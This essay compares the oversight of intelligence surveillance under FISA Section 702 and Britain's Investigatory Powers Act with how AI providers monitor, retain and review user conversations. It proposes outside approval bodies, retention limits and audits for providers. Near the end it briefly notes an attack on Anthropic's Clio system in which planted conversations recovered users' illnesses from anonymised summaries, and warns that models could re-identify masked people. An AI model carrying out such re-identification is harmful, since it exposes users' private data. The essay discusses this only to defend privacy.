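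Congress dealt with that gap in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), which renewed Section 702 for two years. The court must now appoint an amicus for every Section 702 review unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The act also generally limits these reviews to 60 days and requires the court to prefer amici with expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection.

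At the same time, Congress restricted all amici to the specific issues that the court identifies. Goitein objects that outsiders are valuable largely because they raise points the judges have missed. She also expects the preference for intelligence experience to favour former officials, who may share the government's outlook. The restriction seems the more serious problem. A former official can still be a tough critic, and often knows where to look, but under the new rule even the best adviser cannot raise an issue the court has missed. The court's question to its amici in the March 2025 review was useful but narrow. According to ODNI, it asked how some of the government's legal interpretations in a separate drug-trafficking case would affect the Section 702 rules.

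An amicus would probably not have caught the omissions in the Page applications, because the missing facts were in FBI files. The 2024 act has other remedies for cases like his. The government must swear to its factual claims, and the applicant must certify that a government lawyer has been told of any information that might cast doubt on them. If an application relies on information from political organisations or the press, it must identify the source and explain how investigators corroborated the information. Where practicable, one judge should handle every renewal against the same US person. The court must also assign a lawyer to write an analysis of each application that targets a US person, although Walton's letters show that its staff were already doing much the same in 2013.

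These rules make it riskier to mislead the court, but the FBI still decides what the lawyers see. In 2020 the Senate voted 77–19 for an amendment that would have given amici access to evidence the government holds that favours the target, and let them ask the court to send a question to a higher court. The bill that contained the amendment never became law.

### Britain's double lock and the European judgment

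Britain requires two people to agree to its most intrusive surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister first decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, then reviews that decision, and the warrant normally takes effect only if the commissioner approves it. In urgent cases the agency can start on the minister's authority alone, but the commissioner must decide within three working days.

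This "double lock" covers bulk interception as well as warrants against individuals. An analyst who wants to read the bulk-intercepted messages of someone known to be in the British Islands generally needs a further warrant with the same two approvals. The United States has no equivalent for Americans whose messages the NSA collects under Section 702.

The commissioner's test is less demanding in one respect. A FISA Court judge decides whether there is probable cause, whereas a commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions using the principles that courts apply when they review government decisions. Critics of the 2016 act, such as the civil rights group Liberty, warned that commissioners could end up checking only the paperwork. But the commissioners' organisation also employs inspectors, who visit the agencies and examine how they have used their warrants. The commissioners can therefore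 learn from them whether an agency did what it had promised, while the FISA Court has to rely mostly on the Justice Department.

In May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's earlier system in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*. The case began after Snowden's disclosures and concerned a law from 2000 under which a minister alone approved bulk interception. The judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk. They divided the process into stages: the initial interception, automatic searches, an analyst reading messages, and the agency keeping or sharing the results. Because the intrusion on privacy grows at each stage, they required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning an assessment of necessity and proportionality at every stage, independent authorisation at the outset, and supervision and independent review afterwards.

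The British system failed this test in three ways. A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, had authorised the interception. The warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms, or "selectors", that analysts would use. And analysts did not need prior internal approval to use selectors tied to an identifiable person, such as an email address. The judges wanted the approving body to know at least the categories of selectors, though they did not expect an agency to list every one in advance. They also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material, and held that an independent body should approve searches intended to find it.

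The European judgment handles large-scale monitoring better than the American system does. A FISA Court judge either examines one target closely or reviews the rules for all targets. The European judges linked the level of approval to how intrusive the monitoring is, which suits a process that scans many messages and passes a few to human readers.

### What an outside body could approve for AI monitoring

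There seems to be no detailed published proposal for an outside body that would approve how AI providers monitor their users. The closest model is the European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse online. It would have let a court or independent authority order a hosting or messaging company to scan for abuse material for up to two years if there was evidence of a significant risk on that service. EU governments dropped the compulsory orders from their negotiating position in November 2025, after a long dispute over encrypted messages. The Commission wanted to make reluctant companies scan. AI providers already scan, so the question for them is who should set the limits. The suggestions below are therefore untested inferences from the surveillance record.

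An outside body could not approve every decision in advance. Anthropic was banning about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, while the FISA Court handles a few hundred individual applications a year. The body would have to spend most of its time reviewing rules rather than individual decisions.

The simplest thing to approve would be the list of misuse categories that a provider searches for. Someone outside the organisation would then have to agree to each new category, which would guard against the kind of drift that expanded the NSA's watch lists from threats against the President to antiwar groups. But a category can be so broad that it limits very little, as "extremism" would if it covered both a person planning a bombing and a student reading about one. The body should therefore ask the provider to describe the signals it will use to find each kind of misuse, as the European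 judges wanted from Britain.

Detector thresholds are harder to approve, since engineers may adjust them every week and a threshold means little to someone who doesn't know what else the system does. Approving a limit on errors would be better. For example, the body could require that at least a third of the people a provider reports to the police for planning violence are actually planning it, by the best available estimate. Engineers could then change the detectors freely, provided that regular checks of random samples showed they were still within the limit. The limit could be much looser for a provider that only adds a warning to the model's next answer.

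The rules on human review and referral deserve the most attention. They determine which employees can read a conversation, how much of a user's history those employees can open, and what evidence they need before contacting the police. These rules have serious consequences for users and should change slowly enough for a yearly review.

That leaves a small group of searches that an outsider could approve one by one. An employee might want to look up a named person whom no detector has flagged, or read a journalist's conversations to find out who leaked a document. Such searches should be rare. If there were a few hundred a year, approving each one would be practical, as the FISA Court showed when it approved the telephone numbers the NSA wanted to search for in 2009 and again from 2014.

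An approving body that relied on the provider's own description of its systems would repeat the problem with the alert list. To avoid this, the body would need inspectors who can read access logs, compare the running software with the approved rules, and submit invented conversations to test how the detectors and reviewers respond. Britain combines approval and inspection in one organisation, which looks like a better starting point than a court.

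### Delay, expertise and capture

Approval takes time, which is the most obvious objection to requiring it. A provider can't wait for a committee when a user describes an attack planned for tonight. Intelligence law lets agencies act first in emergencies and seek approval afterwards. The US Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance and apply to the FISA Court within seven days, and British ministers have the three-day rule. A provider could do the same for urgent searches and newly discovered kinds of misuse, as long as it has to stop if the body later refuses approval. Most of the system would face no delay, because employees would be working under rules the body had already approved.

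The judges' lack of technical expertise is a greater concern. The NSA later acknowledged that no one there had fully understood the technical design of its telephone records system, so it is not surprising that the judges did not either. AI monitoring systems also change faster than telephone databases. Margulies has proposed a special master for technology at the FISA Court, an expert who would work for the judges, and Britain's commissioners have a Technology Advisory Panel. An AI oversight body would need such experts as permanent staff, and would have to pay them enough to compete with the companies it oversees.

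That competition leads to the problem of capture, where an overseer comes to see things as the organisation it oversees does. Most people who understand how a large AI provider monitors its users have probably worked for one or hope to. Fixed terms, public money, an appointment process outside the companies' control and a record of private contacts between the overseer and the companies would help. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a bill before Congress, would require a written record of the Justice Department's interactions with the FISA Court. Margulies also wants a public advocate at the court to argue against the government. An advocate for users could do the same job in AI monitoring, and should be free to choose which issues to raise.

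Governments could capture the body too. If officials can influence its list of approved categories, they may press it to add political ones, and a provider may find it hard to refuse. In the United States, a public body that told providers what to search for might also turn them into agents of the state, which would make their searches subject to the Fourth Amendment. It would be safer to let the body reject or narrow a provider's monitoring but not demand more. If a government wants providers to look for something new, it should have to pass a law.

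## Minimization: limits on what is kept and shared

Of the rules that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews each year, the minimization procedures matter most to an American whose message the government already holds. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) quotes the legal definition, which has three main parts. First, the Attorney General must adopt specific procedures, suited to the kind of surveillance, that minimize the collection and retention of private information about US persons and prohibit sharing it, as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. Second, an agency may not share information that is not foreign intelligence in a way that identifies a US person, unless the person consents or the name is needed to understand foreign intelligence. Third, agencies may keep evidence of a crime and share it for law enforcement despite both limits.

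Agencies thus have to "minimize" what they collect and keep but "prohibit" sharing, and the FISA Court treats the prohibition as the stricter duty. Both duties are limited by the need for intelligence, so the definition determines very little about what agencies may do until someone writes detailed rules.

### One email under the NSA's rules

If the sales manager in Ohio emails the foreign broker about an order of valves and adds a line about her divorce, the NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency in Connection with Acquisitions* (2024) determine what the agency may keep and share.

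The NSA may collect the email because the broker is a target and received it. If he turns out to have been in Chicago at the time, the agency must treat the email as domestic and promptly destroy it. The NSA's director can make a written exception for that one message if it contains something such as significant foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

Otherwise the email goes into a database, where it can stay for five years after the yearly certification expires. A message collected on the certification's first day can therefore stay for almost six years. Nobody has to read it in that time. An analyst who does read it must decide whether it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, and must destroy it if it clearly contains neither. This email would probably be kept because of what it says about the valves. The line about the divorce would probably be kept too, because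 the rules' example of irrelevant information is a whole communication, not a sentence in one.

Several exceptions suspend or extend the time limit. A senior NSA official can extend it for a whole category of messages, in writing and with notice to the court. The NSA can keep an encrypted message for as long as codebreakers are working on it, and then for five years after they succeed, so encrypting an email may prolong its storage. It can also keep messages that the Justice Department needs for a lawsuit. The department must identify the lawsuit and the material in writing, staff who are not working on the case generally lose access, and the NSA must destroy the material once the need ends.

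An analyst's report about the valves normally masks the sales manager's name. A reader with a need to know can learn it only if it meets one of a list of conditions, such as that her identity is necessary to understand the intelligence or that she may be working for a foreign power. The CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center can receive the original email under their own minimization rules. The NSA can also send unminimized messages to a foreign government for help with translation, if that government keeps no permanent record of the people in them.

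The rules also cover collection that may have been a mistake from the start. If Justice Department reviewers doubt that the broker was a proper target, the NSA has ten business days to start identifying everything it obtained by targeting him, and 90 days to finish restricting its use. If the reviewers finally decide that he was not a proper target, the NSA has another 30 days to destroy the messages and to revise or recall the reports based on them.

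### The upstream ruling of 2011

The most serious test of these rules concerned what the NSA calls "upstream" collection under Section 702, in which it intercepts messages as they cross the internet's main cables. The NSA gets most of its Section 702 messages from the companies that run the accounts. In 2011, upstream collection supplied about 9 percent of the more than 250 million internet communications that the NSA collected each year under Section 702.

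Upstream equipment searched passing traffic for a target's email address and kept anything that contained it. This included messages "about" a target, which were between two other people but mentioned the address. The equipment also could not always separate one message from the next, so when several emails travelled together as one "transaction", the NSA collected all of them if any one mentioned the broker's address.

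The FISA Court had approved Section 702 procedures since 2008 without knowing about these bundles, which the government first described in a letter in May 2011. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011), Judge John Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. One of the others concerned the alert list for telephone records.

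To estimate how many messages sent entirely within the United States it was collecting, the NSA had staff read a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions it had gathered in six months. About a tenth, or 5,081, were bundles of several messages, and ten of those bundles contained a domestic message. The NSA estimated from this that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year. It gave no figure for transactions with only one message, but said they were no more likely than the bundles to contain domestic messages. Bates therefore applied the bundles' rate, about 0.2 percent, to the roughly 11.9 million single messages and got about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year.

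Ten cases are a weak basis for that number, and Bates offered it as a maximum. But even a rate of 0.2 percent produces tens of thousands of messages that Congress never meant the NSA to collect. The bundles also contained tens of thousands of messages belonging to other Americans who had no direct contact with any target.

Bates accepted the collection of bundles, recognizing that they held valuable intelligence and that the NSA had no way of taking only the relevant part. He objected to how the NSA handled them afterwards. An analyst who opened a bundle only had to assess the message she wanted to use. If she noticed a purely domestic message, the NSA deleted the whole bundle. Otherwise, the rest stayed in the database for at least five years with no warning for the next analyst. This approach, Bates wrote, "tends to maximize the retention" of irrelevant information. He ruled that the procedures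 for most bundles violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment, and gave the government the usual 30 days to correct them or stop.

The government chose to correct them. A second *Memorandum Opinion* from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, issued in November 2011, describes the new rules. The NSA had to keep the riskiest bundles in a separate store that only specially trained analysts could open. These were bundles in transit to or from an account holder who was in the United States or whose location was unknown. Any bundle that left the store carried a permanent mark. Before using a message from a bundle, an analyst had to check and record whether it was domestic and whether it had anything to do with a target. An American's message unrelated to a target could be used only to protect against an immediate threat to life. The NSA also cut the storage limit for all upstream internet data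 from five years to two, and barred analysts from searching that data for particular US persons.

Bates had suggested most of these measures himself, and the NSA had them in place within two months of his ruling, which was a success for the court. But the problem had taken much longer to discover, and the judges learned of it only because the government told them.

### Renewed violations and the end of "about" collection

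On October 24, 2016, two days before the court's deadline for the next yearly review, the government told the court that analysts had been breaking the ban on searching upstream data for US persons far more often than previously disclosed. The NSA's Inspector General had found the violations in records from early 2015, and further checks suggested that they were widespread in every period under review. The government had not mentioned those checks at a hearing three weeks earlier. Judge Rosemary Collyer attributed this omission to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA.

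The NSA mainly blamed human error, but the design of its software made errors likely. Some search tools covered several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. Collyer thought it would have been safer to leave the data out unless the analyst chose to include it. In March 2017, after almost five months of work, the NSA was still trying to list all the systems that stored upstream data and all the tools that could search it. In April the government reported that the NSA had also mislabelled some upstream messages as coming from internet companies, which probably exposed them to the banned searches.

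By then the NSA had decided to stop "about" collection, even though it could not filter out those messages without also losing some that were to or from its targets. In its public statement, the NSA (2017) called the violations inadvertent and promised to delete the vast majority of the upstream internet messages it had collected. The court approved the narrower programme in April 2017. Under the 2024 rules, the NSA must destroy any "about" message it comes across.

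According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the NSA could keep intelligence reports, finished transcripts and information it had used to justify new targets, even after deleting the messages they came from. The storage limit for upstream data had been shortened, but by July 2024 it was five years again.

Goitein argues that agencies have repeatedly broken the limits on collecting, keeping, searching and sharing since Section 702 began. The upstream case supports her, but some limits worked better than others. The 2011 search ban depended on every analyst remembering it in every system, and analysts broke it for years before the court knew. Ending "about" collection removed the most troublesome messages at the source, leaving analysts much less to mishandle. That change came almost six years after the government's first letter about the bundles.

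### How long AI providers keep conversations

AI providers also set storage periods, though no court reviews them. Anthropic publishes unusually specific ones for its Claude models:

| Material | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chats of consumers who allow training on them | Five years |
| Chats of consumers who do not | Up to 30 days in back-end storage |
| Chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
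| Feedback, with the related chat | Five years |
| Flagged chats | Up to two years |
| Safety scores of flagged chats | Up to seven years |

The last two periods apply to Anthropic's business customers as well as to consumers.

OpenAI's rules in 2025 were broadly similar. It kept ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, then removed them within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. It stored most developers' traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Google kept chats with its Gemini app for 18 months by default. It kept chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals.

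At the NSA, a person generally has to decide to keep a message past the retention limit. At Anthropic, an automated flag is enough to extend storage from 30 days to two years. In the earlier example of a billion users, the detector for planned violence wrongly flagged about a million people. Under this rule, Anthropic could keep all of their conversations for up to two years, even if a reviewer soon cleared them. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, also quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that lets the company use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training.

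Anthropic can keep safety scores for up to seven years, which can be five years longer than it keeps the conversations they describe. The NSA's reports similarly remained after the upstream messages were deleted. Anthropic has a fair reason to keep scores, which reveal less than conversations and can show whether an account has a history of safety concerns. But once a conversation is deleted, a user who wants to dispute its score or an employee who wants to check it has no text to compare it with, and even a wrong score is the only record left.

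Zero data retention goes further than any of these limits. Staff cannot browse data the provider never kept, and thieves cannot steal it. But the provider also cannot notice misuse that shows only across many sessions, or investigate after an attack. For this reason, providers have made exceptions. In 2025, OpenAI scanned images and files for child sexual abuse material even under zero retention, and kept any it flagged for human review.

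The exception for dangerous capabilities is much broader. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, the Mythos class, on every platform that offers them. The company will apply the same rule to future models with similar abilities, and its terms for other models did not change. The rule depends on what a model can do, so a law firm's contracts are stored for the same 30 days as the prompts of a stranger probing for software flaws. This is crude, but a provider with no stored history has little else to base a rule on. Customers later gained the option of keeping the data in their own cloud storage, which softens the requirement but does not remove it.

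### A court order that overrode deletion

A lawsuit can also prevent a provider from deleting data it promised to delete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other newspapers brought similar cases. The newspapers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of conversations users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

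The order did not affect developers with zero data retention, or customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. For more than four months, most other users did not get the deletion they had been promised. In October, Wang approved the two sides' agreement to end the general duty to preserve logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, and to keep saving logs from certain accounts the newspapers had identified. In November, Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order too, in January 2026.

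A court has good reason to stop a company from destroying evidence, and intelligence agencies can also be required to preserve it. But the NSA's rules require the Justice Department to specify the targets or accounts and the time period it needs, whereas Wang's order initially covered nearly every user and was narrowed only later. OpenAI did restrict access to the saved logs to a small legal and security team. A provider can't rule out a court order to keep data, but it can prepare by proposing a sample early, storing preserved conversations separately, and telling users which deletions it has suspended.

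### When the reader is a model

Many minimization rules were written for human analysts, who read slowly and leave records when they make requests. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a July 2026 essay in Just Security, argues that language models therefore undermine two of the main protections.

The first is the five-year storage limit. Messages mostly reach that limit because nobody has found a reason to keep them, and finding reasons takes an analyst's time. A language model could write a plausible foreign intelligence justification for every message in a database. An official would still have to approve each justification, but approval means less when there are 100,000 to sign. Analysts might also mark more messages as useful in the hope that a model will one day find a connection they missed. The five-year limit would remain, but it would apply to far less data.

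Masking has a different weakness. A request to unmask a name normally leaves a record, but a model that can compare many reports might work out, without any request, that the unnamed American who sells valves, lives in Ohio and visited a trade fair in May is a particular sales manager. No record would then show that anyone had learned her name. This ability also weakens limits on searches, because a model can search by meaning and find a person without anyone typing her name. It may also identify the wrong person without indicating any uncertainty.

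The Just Security essay argues that the danger is greatest under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that allows bulk collection abroad without court involvement. It calls on Congress to make agencies show that storage limits and masking still work when they use these models. It presents no evidence that an agency has used a model to justify keeping messages in bulk or to unmask Americans, so its claims concern what the rules would permit. The claim about masking is easier to believe, and the attack on Clio supports it, since planted conversations were used to recover illnesses from summaries that contained no names. The claim about storage depends more on how officials behave, and a court could respond by limiting how many extensions one person may approve in a day.

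Models could also make some rules work better. The NSA must destroy domestic messages "upon recognition", but Bates doubted that analysts busy looking for intelligence would recognise many of them. A model could check every message for signs that both parties were in the United States, and delete or set aside the ones it found years before their retention period ended. The NSA's rules already provide for such work under "processing", which includes automatic sorting and labelling. The term excludes automated analysis that produces information and puts it to investigative use, even if no person looks at the messages. By that definition, a model that labels an email as domestic is processing it, while one that uses the email to suggest investigating someone is doing something closer to an analyst's job.

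AI providers need the same distinction, since models already do most of their reading. Rules that depend on human effort, such as requiring a written reason for each extension, are much weaker when writing a reason takes no effort. Removing names protects people only from readers who cannot work out who they are. Deletion works much better, because no model can read a conversation that is gone from every system. Limits on access also still work if the model can open only what the employee using it may open. But deletion does not remove everything. Anthropic tells users who withdraw permission for training that their data will stay in models it has already trained.

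### What a provider's rules should contain

A provider could borrow the structure of the NSA's procedures and fix the weaknesses that the upstream case exposed. It would start by limiting what it stores, and would have to justify keeping each kind of data by naming the misuse it hopes to find. The 30-day rule for the most capable models fits this approach, but keeping everyone's data for longer in case it proves useful would not.

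An automated flag should extend storage only briefly, perhaps by 60 days, until a person has looked at the conversation. If the reviewer upholds the flag, the two-year period can start. If she dismisses it, the conversation and its score should be deleted on the ordinary schedule. Reviewers could not look at a million flags in 60 days, so the provider would have to raise its thresholds or let most of the flags lapse. The limit is meant to force that choice, because otherwise a bad detector has no consequences for the provider while its users' conversations accumulate. Some flags matter only as part of a pattern, so a provider may want to keep those scores for longer. It should then keep enough of the text for someone to check them.

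Reviewers rarely need to know who a user is to judge a conversation. They could see only an account number and request the name when they had to act on the conversation, with each request recorded. Users can often be identified from what they write anyway, and a model with access to billing records or the internet could identify many more. The provider should therefore deny its reviewing models access to those sources, and regularly pay outsiders to try to identify users from what reviewers see.

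The NSA's duty to recall reports is also worth copying. If a provider finds that a detector was faulty, it should trace every score, ban and warning that resulted from that detector and tell everyone who received the information, including the police if the provider reported a user to them. This is only possible if each score is stored with a record of which detector produced it. The NSA took months to find everywhere it kept upstream data, so a provider should have a list of where its own data is kept before it needs to recall anything.

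Finally, the rules should treat a model's review of conversations like a human's whenever its output affects how the provider treats a user. Software that deletes old chats or sorts them by language needs no special permission. But when a model goes back through a user's last two years of conversations and recommends a ban, it is doing a human investigator's work, and the provider should record why the review was done, which conversations the model opened and who approved the review.

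## Rules for searching stored communications

Minimization rules determine how long an agency may keep an American's message. While the message is stored, the rules on who may search for it are that person's main protection. The FBI's searches of Section 702 data are the best-documented test of such rules, because Justice Department auditors have checked samples of the searches for years and reported the results to the FISA Court.

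### What counts as a proper search

FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve stored messages, or data about them, that an agency has not yet minimized. Under the standard in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), almost every query must have a foreign intelligence purpose, be supported by specific facts and use a narrow search term, as described earlier.

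Suppose the foreign broker tells a colleague by email that the sales manager in Ohio has agreed to mislabel a shipment. An FBI agent investigating the broker could then search for the sales manager's email address. The agent could not search for everyone who attended the same trade fair, because no specific fact connects each of them to the broker's business.

The standard requires information about a US person to be necessary for protecting the country against a threat, while information about a foreigner only has to relate to one. In February 2025 the court found proposed rules for surveillance of drug traffickers deficient, partly because they did not spell out this difference.

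### How the FBI broke the rules

Auditors found few problems in the first years of Section 702. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that improper searches began to rise in about 2016. Many FBI staff misunderstood the standard for searches. They ran whole lists of names through the database to check for anything damaging, and gave one reason for the list instead of a reason for each name. The "batch job" function let them search for thousands of terms at once, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

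In October 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's searches violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The other three agencies with access to the data already required analysts to write down why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence. The FBI did not, which left auditors with little to check. It began requiring reasons in 2019, but staff could pick one from a drop-down menu. They could also run the search first, as long as they gave a reason before opening the results.

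The violations continued in 2020 and 2021, when FBI staff searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Some of these people may have committed crimes, but breaking into the Capitol does not by itself make someone likely to appear in the emails of foreign intelligence targets, and the staff had no specific facts suggesting that the Capitol suspects would.

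Other violations were accidental. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it, much as the NSA's tools had done with upstream data. Officials had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a warning of an attack, but it led some staff to search Americans' private messages without knowing it.

By September 2021 the court was calling the problems "substantial and persistent", but it kept approving the programme. EFF (2023), a digital rights group, complained that the judges had given the FBI "all-but-endless do-overs".

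### What the yearly numbers count

ODNI publishes an estimate of the number of FBI searches for US persons in each twelve-month period. The last figure in this table comes from an FBI letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*.

| Twelve months ending in November | FBI queries about US persons |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
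| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These are counts of unique search terms. They include terms used in improper searches and in searches that found nothing. In 2025, only 28 percent of the terms returned any Section 702 data, down from 38 percent the year before.

Another widely quoted figure, 278,000, appears to be the number of improper FBI searches, though some sources treat it as the total. It can't be the total, because the FBI searched for US persons more than 3.8 million times in the two years to November 2021 alone. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article, applies the figure to searches between 2020 and early 2022 that did not meet legal standards, which fits the official totals. Dividing 278,000 by 3.8 million would not give an error rate, because auditors read only some of the searches and so cannot have found every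 violation.

The rise in 2025 may have an innocent explanation. Prosecutors must give defendants any evidence that favours them, and the FBI sometimes searches Section 702 data to find it. According to The American Prospect, such searches for US persons rose from 113 to 1,083. If the FBI's total includes them, they account for about half of the increase. The counts alone don't show why the searches rose, but Goitein told the magazine that either the FBI had become much more careful about defendants' rights or it was misusing these searches, and that she thought misuse more likely.

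### The reforms of 2021 to 2024

The FBI made most of its changes under pressure from the court and from senior Justice Department officials:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June to August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in |
| June 2021 | A lawyer must approve batch jobs of 100 or more queries, and from 2023 all batch jobs |
| Autumn 2021 | Users must write their own reason for each search for a US person, and from 2023 must do so before searching |
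| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches about politicians and journalists; a lawyer must approve those about religious organisations |
| June 2023 | Staff who repeatedly break the rules through carelessness face growing penalties |

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 wrote most of these rules into law and added others. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve every search for a US person, except when a life is at risk. The FBI has so far let only lawyers give this approval. The act also requires the Justice Department to audit each of these searches within 180 days, and bans nearly all searches whose only purpose is to find evidence of a crime.

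The largest fall in searches followed the first two changes. Part of it would have happened anyway, because one investigation of foreign hackers had produced most of the increase in 2021. But the 2022 total was 86 percent below the 2020 total, which suggests that the new default and the check on batch jobs also reduced searches.

Error rates matter too, because a drop in the number of searches does not prove that staff search more carefully. HSToday reported on an FBI audit that found 96 percent of queries complied after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, a result the FBI called "a 14% improvement". The FISA Court's opinions put the share of audited queries that failed the legal standard at 1.8 percent in April 2023, 4.2 percent in April 2024, 1.1 percent in September 2024 and 0.9 percent in March 2025. The samples come from different offices, and in the latest group 11.6 percent of one office's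 audited queries failed.

The Inspector General examined the first year under the 2024 act. Justice Department auditors had reviewed 9,089 searches, including repeats, that the FBI labelled as concerning US persons, and found 127 violations. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard: in 37 the user mistyped the search term, in 13 they left out a filter that would have narrowed the search, and in 18 they lacked enough facts. Most of the other violations were searches without the required approval.

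Adam Klein, who directs a national security centre at the University of Texas and supports Section 702, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in January that these findings show the reforms are working (Klein, 2026, *Prepared Statement of Adam I. Klein*). The Inspector General was more cautious. His office relied on the auditors' judgements without rechecking individual searches, and he thought one year was too short to conclude that the problems were over.

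The reforms may also have discouraged useful searches. Several officials told the Inspector General that they feared staff were missing threats. The FBI suspends an employee's access as soon as a violation is discovered, according to ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and some staff call the consequences "FISA jail". But nobody has studied why searches fell, and none of the staff the Inspector General interviewed admitted to being reluctant to search.

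### The filtering tools

All these figures leave out searches made with the "advanced filter function" in the FBI's main database. A user chose a case number or a target's account and saw a list of the people who had communicated with the target. The user could then pick someone from the list and read that person's messages.

An FBI tool let users sort communications they already had by selecting a person, which raised the question of whether each selection counted as a new search. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the FISA Court that each selection ran a query, with that person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the tool off. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), department officials had learned of the tool in August 2024. The FBI had not counted searches for Americans made with the tool, recorded reasons for them or obtained approval,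 and nobody had audited them. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, but the court's opinion confirms how the tool worked and that the department had no historical data for checking its use.

The true number of searches in 2024 is therefore unknown, according to a Just Security essay on the query statistics. The count of 127 violations also covers only searches that the FBI recorded. The unrecorded searches may have been unusually intrusive, because everyone on the filter's list had exchanged messages with a target, whereas most ordinary queries find nothing.

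The court also had doubts about an automated NSA system that let analysts search Section 702 data for accounts the agency was watching under Executive Order 12333, without confirming that each search met the standard. The government argued that its policies for choosing those accounts made the searches proper, but the court was not fully persuaded and asked for more information.

The problem with filters seems to have continued after the FBI's first tool. On March 17, 2026, the FISA Court renewed its approval of the Section 702 procedures in an opinion that was still secret when EPIC, a privacy group, sued for it in November. *The New York Times* obtained talking points about the opinion that the administration had sent to members of Congress. According to The American Prospect's account of the *Times* report, the judge objected to agencies' tools for processing messages and required the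 agencies to redesign the filters to follow the rules on searches for Americans. The Brennan Center, citing the *Times* and *The Washington Post*, adds that the FBI had been using a second filter like the first, and that the NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools.

Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told colleagues in April that the court had found "major compliance problems" that directly affected Americans' constitutional rights. In a June letter, Wyden (2026) used a stronger phrase, "serious abuses", and put the details in a classified document. None of these public accounts names anyone an agency improperly searched for using the filters, or gives the number of searches.

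### The dispute over warrants

The reforms still let the executive branch approve its own searches. Critics want a judge to approve searches for Americans' communications, and in early 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold that the Constitution generally requires this approval.

The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) tells the history of the case. In 2011, authorities arrested Hasbajrami, a permanent U.S. resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of the evidence had come from Section 702 surveillance.

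The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the government could collect a defendant's emails to foreign targets without a warrant. But it treated a later search of those emails as a separate event that had to be reasonable in itself. It compared the emails to a mobile phone, which police may take from a person they arrest but generally need a warrant to search. It sent the case back to the district court to examine the searches.

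That court ruled that a search for a US person presumptively requires a warrant. The foreign intelligence exception applies only if the government shows that getting a warrant would have hindered urgent work. The FBI had searched for Hasbajrami over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that a warrant would have frustrated the FBI's aims. Hasbajrami still could not exclude the evidence, because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith. His second appeal was pending in March 2026.

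The FISA Court takes the opposite view. It considers whether the Section 702 programme as a whole is reasonable, and it does not require a warrant for each search. Klein defends that position, arguing that the database belongs to the government, that an analyst could lawfully have read each message when it arrived, and that the FBI receives only a small share of what Section 702 collects.

Klein's practical argument is stronger. A search is most useful when an agent has just received a tip, but at that point the agent rarely has probable cause. In 2024 the FBI revealed that a search had linked someone in the United States to a foreign terrorist group, and that agents had then stopped an attack within weeks. Many other searches concern victims of hacking or espionage whom the FBI wants to warn. Klein also cites the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas. Before the shooting, investigators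 failed to search for further messages between the gunman and a terrorist cleric. The case shows the value of searching, but no warrant rule prevented the investigators from doing so.

Wyden replies that his bill has exceptions for emergencies, and that in all his years on the Intelligence Committee he has not heard a convincing security argument against requiring a warrant. In 2024, an amendment to require one failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie.

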